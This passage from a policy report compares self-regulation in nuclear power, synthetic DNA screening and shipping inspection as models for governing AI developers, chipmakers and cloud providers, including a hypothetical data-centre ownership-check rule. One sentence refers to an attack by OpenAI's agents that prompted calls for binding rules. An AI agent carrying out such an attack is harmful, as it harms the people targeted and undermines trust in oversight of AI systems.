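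Researchers cannot easily make that separation, because every operator joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison. Later quantitative work has examined whether competition harms safety. Utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures. Competition thus did not ruin the arrangement, though the same federal inspectors still oversaw both groups of reactors.

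### The regulator behind INPO

Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses every reactor and can shut it down. King and Lenox quote Rees, who called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. Each time the NRC made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how much industry self-regulation depended on the government's power to close plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the operating company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's two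 most senior executives soon left. INPO's criticism helped to force them out, but only after the government had stopped the plant from earning money.

Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC missed a large cavity that acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers discovered it in 2002. Critics have also doubted that the NRC is a serious threat to operators. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group POGO counted 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 and complained that the agency had closed 33 of them without requiring anything of operators. If the count is fair, INPO worked alongside a regulator that was often reluctant to write rules. But the NRC could still close a plant, and operators could not rule that out.

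The oil industry looked to INPO as a model after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. William Reilly, a co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill, said that a similar body for offshore drilling would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its final report, the commission concluded that the industry would not reduce its risks adequately without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would not be enough. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, then set up a safety centre. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby for nuclear power, because it thinks that lobbying would destroy its objectivity and credibility.

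### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make and ship DNA to match genetic sequences that laboratories send them. Most orders are harmless, but a few could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. In 2009, five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to screen their own sales, which makes it the nearest precedent for an AI supply chain in which sellers check buyers.

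A member compares each gene order with a shared database of sequences from regulated pathogens. If the software finds a match, a biologist examines it. The member also verifies the customer's identity and institution, and checks whether the customer is on any government's sanctions list. Someone who orders a gene from a dangerous pathogen must show a legitimate need for it, such as vaccine research. Members refuse suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and can alert the police or security services.

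The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for gene synthesis, but this doesn't show what share of risky orders they receive. A supplier outside the consortium saves the cost of screening and may win customers who find the questions tiresome. Members' disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper, because the cost of having a biologist review suspicious matches does not fall as fast. *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care in Australia, describes the general problem that voluntary compliance by most companies may depend on someone imposing the code on the few that free-ride.

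Consortium membership also does not guarantee good screening. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers, including members, and 36 shipped material that effective screening should have stopped. Suppliers and the makers of their screening software have done better at working together to fix known weaknesses. When Microsoft researchers found a flaw in several screening programs, they shared it in confidence, and most of the makers had improved their programs before the researchers published in October 2025.

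Governments first tried to help suppliers that screened through guidance and purchasing power. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024, the White House issued a framework that would have required scientists with federal grants to buy from suppliers that screened. This would have brought customers to those suppliers, whether or not they belonged to the consortium. But in May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version.

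Legislators have since turned to compulsory rules. The European Commission included screening duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to support such laws, because their competitors would have to bear the same costs.

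### Conditions for effective self-policing

In the article for the Tuck School of Business, King considers a real sanction the most important condition for such a regime to work, followed by impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules. Nuclear power and DNA synthesis suggest two more conditions: one member's failure must hurt the others, and few companies can remain outside the regime.

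| Condition | AI developers | Chipmakers | Cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the rest | Partly; rivals may also gain customers | Partly; a smuggling scandal can bring stricter rules for all | Partly, for the same reason |
| Others can check compliance | Only with access to models and test records | At the factory, but much less after the sale | Identity and chip-hours, but rarely the purpose |
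| A serious sanction stands behind the rules | In the EU; limited in the United States | Export law, for destinations and buyers | Export law, mainly for Chinese customers |
| Few companies remain outside | No; xAI and Chinese developers are outside the Forum | Few foundries, but Huawei and SMIC would stay out | No; new providers enter quickly |

AI developers share a reputation, as the nuclear utilities did. The attack by OpenAI's agents led to calls for rules that would bind every developer. But a developer can take customers from a rival that has to withdraw its model, while a utility in Ohio gained almost nothing when a reactor in Pennsylvania closed. A developer may therefore welcome damage to a competitor's reputation, as long as the government doesn't step in.

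Peer inspection is also harder for AI developers than for nuclear plants. An engineer visiting another plant can copy its maintenance routine without harming it, but a visitor who reads a competitor's training methods could take away that competitor's main advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this problem by testing each other's public models, but those tests showed little of how either company worked. A permanent staff of inspectors, supplemented by university experts, could see more than competitors would show each other. INPO's budget gives some idea of the cost.

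The sanction a developer faces depends on where it sells. In the EU, the Commission's power to order a model off the market backs a private standards body, somewhat as the NRC does in the nuclear industry. California's civil penalties are small for a company with billions in revenue. American insurers could refuse cover to developers with poor safety records, as the nuclear insurer can, but no federal law requires developers to insure against a catastrophe. Congress could require that insurance without writing any technical standards.

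Chipmakers resemble DNA suppliers because both can screen a customer before delivery. DNA suppliers have the great advantage of being able to tell from an order what the product is, whereas a server of AI chips looks the same whether the buyer wants to forecast the weather or train a model for cyberattacks. Chip sellers can therefore police where chips go and who owns them much better than how they are used. The concentration of foundries helps them, since an agreement that included TSMC would affect almost every major chip designer outside China.

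Cloud providers can still cut a customer off after the sale, but like the members of the gene synthesis consortium, they can't stop other companies from serving the customers they refuse. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google refused customers that would not explain a large training run, a smaller provider could accept them. The November 2026 rule on remote access reduces the incentive to serve Chinese customers abroad, but not the incentive to serve an American developer that wants to avoid questions about safety.

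### Whether a dozen firms can do better

Responsible Care had more than 100 members, and FINRA supervises thousands of firms. One could argue that a dozen AI companies would police one another better than either, because they know each other's work and would soon notice a cheat. The economist Mancur Olson gave a further reason, which King and Lenox apply to trade associations. In a small group, one member may gain so much from a shared benefit that it pays for it even if the others contribute nothing. If the companies share the damage from an accident equally, each will pay for a measure that prevents it when:

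shared damage ÷ number of companies > cost of the measure

Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and prevents an accident that would cost the industry 60 in lost trust. In an industry of four companies, each would lose 15 from the accident, so even a selfish company would pay for the measure. In an industry of 100, each would lose only 0.6 and would rather leave the expense to others.

If the measure also delays a product and the company loses another 10 in sales, the total cost is 20, and even four companies are too many. The formula also counts only damage to the industry. A few companies that dominate a market can agree to protect their reputation without protecting the public, for example by keeping quiet about a weakness they all share.

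A small group finds it harder to punish a member. An association of 160 chemical companies could expel one and lose little. If the Frontier Model Forum expelled one of its six members, it would lose a large part of its income and would no longer know what that company was building.

The three cases fit the small-group argument only loosely. INPO, with a few dozen utilities, has the best record, but the NRC also regulated its members. The gene synthesis consortium began with only five companies but could not make their competitors screen orders. Responsible Care, the largest of the three, seems to have prevented accidents but not cut pollution, so the same members behaved differently depending on who would bear the harm.

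## Codes in law and industry regimes compared in shipping

Governments and private companies both enforce safety rules on merchant ships. An intergovernmental body writes codes that countries put into their own law. Private firms called classification societies write technical rules for hulls and engines and survey ships against them. They can also withdraw a ship's "class", without which the owner will struggle to find insurance or cargo. Many governments also hire these societies to do the official surveys, so one surveyor may check a ship against both sets of rules on the same day.

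### One code from text to sanction

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency with more than 170 member countries, adopted the International Safety Management Code in 1993. The code requires a shipping company to write down how it operates and maintains its ships safely, to name someone ashore with direct access to top management, and to report and correct failures. It was at first a recommendation, but in 1994 governments added a chapter to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea that made the code compulsory, from July 1998 for tankers and passenger ships and from July 2002 for most other cargo ships.

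IMO can amend the convention's technical rules without waiting for every parliament to approve. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the member governments, or governments with more than half of the world's merchant tonnage, object in time. But IMO cannot board a ship or fine its owner. It audits governments, which enforce the rules on ships.

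The flag state is the country where the owner registers the ship. It writes the code into its law, issues the certificates, and can fine the company or remove the ship from its register. Its authority covers the ship everywhere, but it does not have officials everywhere, and a ship registered in Liberia may never go there. Most flag states with large international registers therefore delegate surveys to classification societies, which have engineers in ports around the world. For the safety management code, a society audits both the company's office and the ship. The society can refuse a certificate, but it cannot stop the ship from sailing, and the owner can try another society.

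The port state, the country whose port a ship is visiting, can stop the ship from sailing. Its inspectors start by checking the certificates and walking around the ship. If they find "clear grounds", such as a crew unfamiliar with essential safety procedures, they can inspect in more detail, according to Maritime Cyprus' *Loss Prevention* (2025). For example, if a ship has a valid safety management certificate but nobody on board can start the emergency fire pump, the inspector can detain the ship until the crew can start it, and report the failure to the flag state and the classification society. Port states also apply the main conventions to ships from countries that never joined them, so an owner cannot avoid those rules in port by registering a ship in such a country.

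Port states coordinate these inspections through regional agreements. The oldest is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which has 26 active European members and Canada. Its inspectors made 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found defects in 60% of them, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18% of inspections, and banned 19 ships from the region's ports. The detention rate was 4.03% in 2024 and 2.94% in 2020, and the Paris MoU could not trace the increase to any particular kind of defect. Failures under the safety management code were the most common single type of defect, with 2,322 cases.

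### Flags and societies that compete for owners

A flag state earns fees from the ships on its register, and a strict one can lose ships to a lenient one. Classification societies face the same pressure because shipowners choose and pay them, as polluting plants in Gujarat used to choose their auditors. In *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?*, Cariou and Wolff examined six years of inspections of 7,500 vessels. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and society, as were ships that had changed before.

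Port states respond by publishing the results. Paris MoU ranks every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years as white, grey or black. It treats a detention rate of 7% as the yardstick and allows for chance. A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

N × 0.07 + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

where N is the number of inspections. The white list uses the same formula with minus signs in place of the plus signs, and a flag generally has to stay below the result. The factor of 1.645 corresponds to a confidence level of 95%.

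| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | White limit | Black limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | 104 | 140 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | 6 | 18 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4 | 15 | Black |

Sierra Leone has a slightly lower detention rate than Panama but is on the grey list, because its 172 inspections are too few to rule out chance.

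The ranking has commercial consequences because a ship can qualify as low-risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if its flag is on the white list and has undergone an IMO audit. Panama returned to the white list in July 2026 after its government backed an effort to purge the register of substandard ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"*. The ranking is based on a count of what inspectors found on individual ships, whereas the FATF grey list rests on experts' judgement.

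The Paris MoU also ranks the societies, counting only detentions for defects that a society should have caught. The Norwegian society DNV had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections from 2023 to 2025, or about 0.1%. A group of small societies that the table combines as "other" had 35 in 342, or about 10%. Small societies may attract worse ships, but a gap this large is hard to explain by that alone.

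### The loss of the Erika

The Maltese-registered tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. The French navy rescued the whole crew, but the oil fouled several hundred kilometres of coast. The *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, by the French commission of enquiry into accidents at sea (CPEM), traces the ship's history from its construction in 1975 through eight names, three flags, four classification societies and four managers.

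The Italian society RINA took over the ship in June 1998. One of its surveyors had already examined the ship in Turkey, found defects in practically every area he checked, and called for major repairs. After a shipyard in Montenegro had worked on the ship, RINA carried out its most stringent type of survey and gave the ship its highest class. The owners paid RINA, which also certified the ship on Malta's behalf, including under the safety management code. RINA completed its last annual survey on 22 November 1999, with an inspection of the ballast tanks.

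The ship sank 20 days later. Investigators concluded that it would have held together if it had been as seaworthy as the societies claimed, according to MarineLink's *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion* (2000). Oil & Gas Journal's *French report says corrosion weakened the tanker Erika* (2000) reports that parts of the ship were 30% to 50% corroded. RINA maintained that it had acted correctly and attributed the loss to cracking that began with a small failure or leak low in the hull. But MarineLink also reported that RINA had not gathered information on eight sister ships, all of which had suffered structural problems.

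Two other private safeguards did not keep the *Erika* in port. The leading societies had agreed that a society taking over a ship must accept its predecessor's outstanding recommendations and report back on them, and the ship's French charterer, an oil company, had its own department for vetting ships. CPEM observed that the visible parts of the hull had aged better than the internal structure, which was much harder to inspect. A port inspector on board for a few hours also sees mostly the visible parts, so port inspections can catch a careless crew more reliably than a careless survey of the ship's steel.

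Governments then tightened both kinds of control. IMO brought forward the retirement of single-hull tankers like the *Erika*. The EU increased its supervision of societies that work for its member countries, and since 2009 the European Commission has been able to fine them. A French court convicted RINA of causing pollution through negligence in 2008, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off its coast in 2002, Spain sued the ship's society, the American Bureau of Shipping, in New York and lost. RINA is now in the Paris MoU's highest category, with 25 detentions attributed to it in 6,878 inspections.

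### The effect of port inspections

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used 4,080 Swedish observations from 1996 to 2001. From the 874 repeat inspections among them, they estimated that ships had 63% fewer defects at the next inspection. Owners apparently repair much of what inspectors find. But a ship inspected at an unusually bad moment would probably have fewer defects later anyway, and fewer defects do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

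A larger study by the same researchers, *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010), is less encouraging. It analysed 42,071 inspections in the Indian Ocean region from 2002 to 2009. After controlling for ship age and type, it found that a ship with a fire-safety defect at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one at the next. It found no significant persistence for management defects, which the safety management code covers. Paperwork costs less to correct than an old ship's steel, though it can also lapse again more easily.

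The effect on accidents is harder to measure, because nobody records the accidents that an inspection prevented. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2007) combined 183,819 inspections with casualty records over six years and could measure an effect on very serious casualties but not on lesser ones. *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2008) compared ships that had a casualty with similar ships that did not, and found that detention was mostly not a significant factor in reducing the risk. Knapp and Franses blamed poor coordination, since several authorities and private vetting firms may inspect the same ship within a short time without sharing their results or following up on repairs.

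Port inspection therefore seems to improve ships' condition, though the evidence that it prevents disasters is weaker. It also gives the public a record of which flag states and classification societies fail, which the private grades of American nuclear plants never provided.

### One rule for data centres under both arrangements

Suppose governments and cloud companies both want a rule that a data centre must verify who a customer is, and who ultimately owns it, before letting it use 5,000 or more H100 chips. Unlike the American rule of November 2026, this one applies to customers of every nationality. An invented company, Delta, wants 6,000 chips, and its only shareholder is a holding company with secret owners.

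Under a soft code, each host country writes the rule into its law. Licensed auditors check the data centres' records, much as classification societies survey ships, and report to the national regulator. Under an industry-run regime, cloud providers form an association, adopt the same text as a standard and hire the same auditors.

| | Soft code in national law | Industry-run regime |
|---|---|---|
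| Deciding whom the rule binds | Every data centre in a country that adopts the code | Providers that join |
| Writing the rule | Governments negotiate, then legislate | Members' experts draft, members vote |
| Finding out what happened | Regulator and auditors can demand records by law | Auditors see what members agreed to show |
| Judging the case | Regulator, with appeal to a court | Panel of the association |
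| Imposing a sanction | Fine, order to disconnect the customer, loss of permit | Warning, agreed fine, expulsion |
| Speed of change | Usually years | Possibly weeks |
| Coverage of outsiders | Complete within adopting countries, none elsewhere | None |
| Consistency across borders | Common text, uneven enforcement | Common audits for members |

If Delta refuses to name its owners, an honest data centre turns it away under either arrangement. If a data centre accepts Delta anyway, the regulator can fine the data centre and order it to disconnect Delta that day, whether or not it belongs to any association. The association can expel the data centre, but the data centre can then keep serving Delta as a non-member unless its chip supplier or insurer insists on membership.

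Neither arrangement guarantees that the data centre learns who really owns a customer. The *Erika* belonged to a Maltese company controlled by two Liberian ones, and CPEM could not establish with certainty who was behind them, even after a major disaster. A data centre's sales department is unlikely to find out more about who is behind Delta's holding company. A regulator could at least ask foreign governments for ownership records, if those governments kept them.

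As under the American rule, Delta could also stay below the threshold by splitting its order between two data centres. Somebody would have to add up the rentals to notice this. An association could do so quickly with a shared register, but its members would be reluctant to show rivals their customer lists, and sharing them could cause antitrust problems. Regulators could pool the data more safely. The Paris MoU's members already share inspection results this way, using a database that an EU agency maintains, but Knapp and Franses found little such sharing between regions.

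The association can change its rules faster than governments can. After the *Erika* sank in December 1999, governments agreed in April 2001 to retire single-hull tankers earlier. The change took effect in September 2002, 33 months after the sinking, which was quick for an international rule. If the compute used for frontier models kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 45-fold in that time. Governments could reduce this problem by letting a technical committee adjust the threshold. The association could adjust it at its next meeting, though its members might hesitate to lower it if they would lose customers as a result.

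The gaps in coverage also differ. In a hypothetical case, 100 data centres are spread evenly over five countries. Four countries adopt the code, and 80% of the data centres in each country belong to the association. Each arrangement alone covers 80 data centres, but the law misses all 20 in one country, while the association misses four in every country. With both in place, only the four non-members in the country without the code remain uncovered. That is a large improvement for ordinary customers, but a customer with something to hide could still avoid both arrangements by using one of those four.

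Shipping gives governments little reason to expect consistent enforcement across countries. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) puts the 2025 detention rate at 4.18% in the Paris region and 0.85% in the United States. The Nautical Institute's *Casualties, fatigue and port state control at the IMO* (2025) gives a worldwide average of 2.87% for 2024. Different ships call at different ports, which explains some of the gap. But Mejia and colleagues found that fire-safety defects made up a larger share of inspectors' findings in Australia than elsewhere, even for ships of similar age, type and flag, so inspectors probably also have different priorities. In customer checks, one country might accept a copy of a director's passport while another demanded the full chain of owners. An association could avoid this among its members by using one audit manual,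 as long as local privacy laws allowed the same questions everywhere.

### Computing power never comes into port

The comparison with ships fails when it comes to port inspection. A ship has to enter other countries' territory to earn money, and while it is there, an inspector can board it and hold an asset worth millions. A data centre stays where its owner built it and delivers computing power over a network. If Brazil suspects that a data centre in another country is skipping customer checks, it never gets a chance to inspect the building or detain the chips.

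The Paris MoU, whose members inspect ships that call at their ports, warns that some substandard ships now pass through members' coastal waters without stopping and so escape its normal inspections. It also reports a rise in false flags and fraudulent certificates. Ships that escape inspection this way are an exception, but a foreign regulator of data centres would normally have no equivalent of a port call at which to inspect them.

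The nearest equivalent to a port call is a delivery of chips, when the exporting country can ask questions and refuse a licence. But a ship may be inspected several times a year, whereas a data centre can run for years on the chips it has. A country could also forbid its own companies to rent from data centres that fail the checks. Those data centres would lose business unless all their customers were in other countries.

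In one respect, host countries are in a stronger position than flag states. A shipowner can change flags with some paperwork, but a data centre operator cannot move to a more lenient country without leaving its building and power supply behind. The host's officials can also visit the site at any time. But a customer such as Delta can move more easily than any ship, because it can copy its files to another provider within hours or days. Lenient host countries would therefore attract customers before they attracted new data centres.

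Published rankings would also be less useful for data centres. The Paris MoU ranks a flag only after at least 30 inspections in three years. A country with two large data centres, each inspected once a year, would have only six in that time, too few to distinguish a lax regulator from bad luck. Instead of relying on statistics, evaluators would have to examine each data centre in depth and check a sample of its customers against ownership records.
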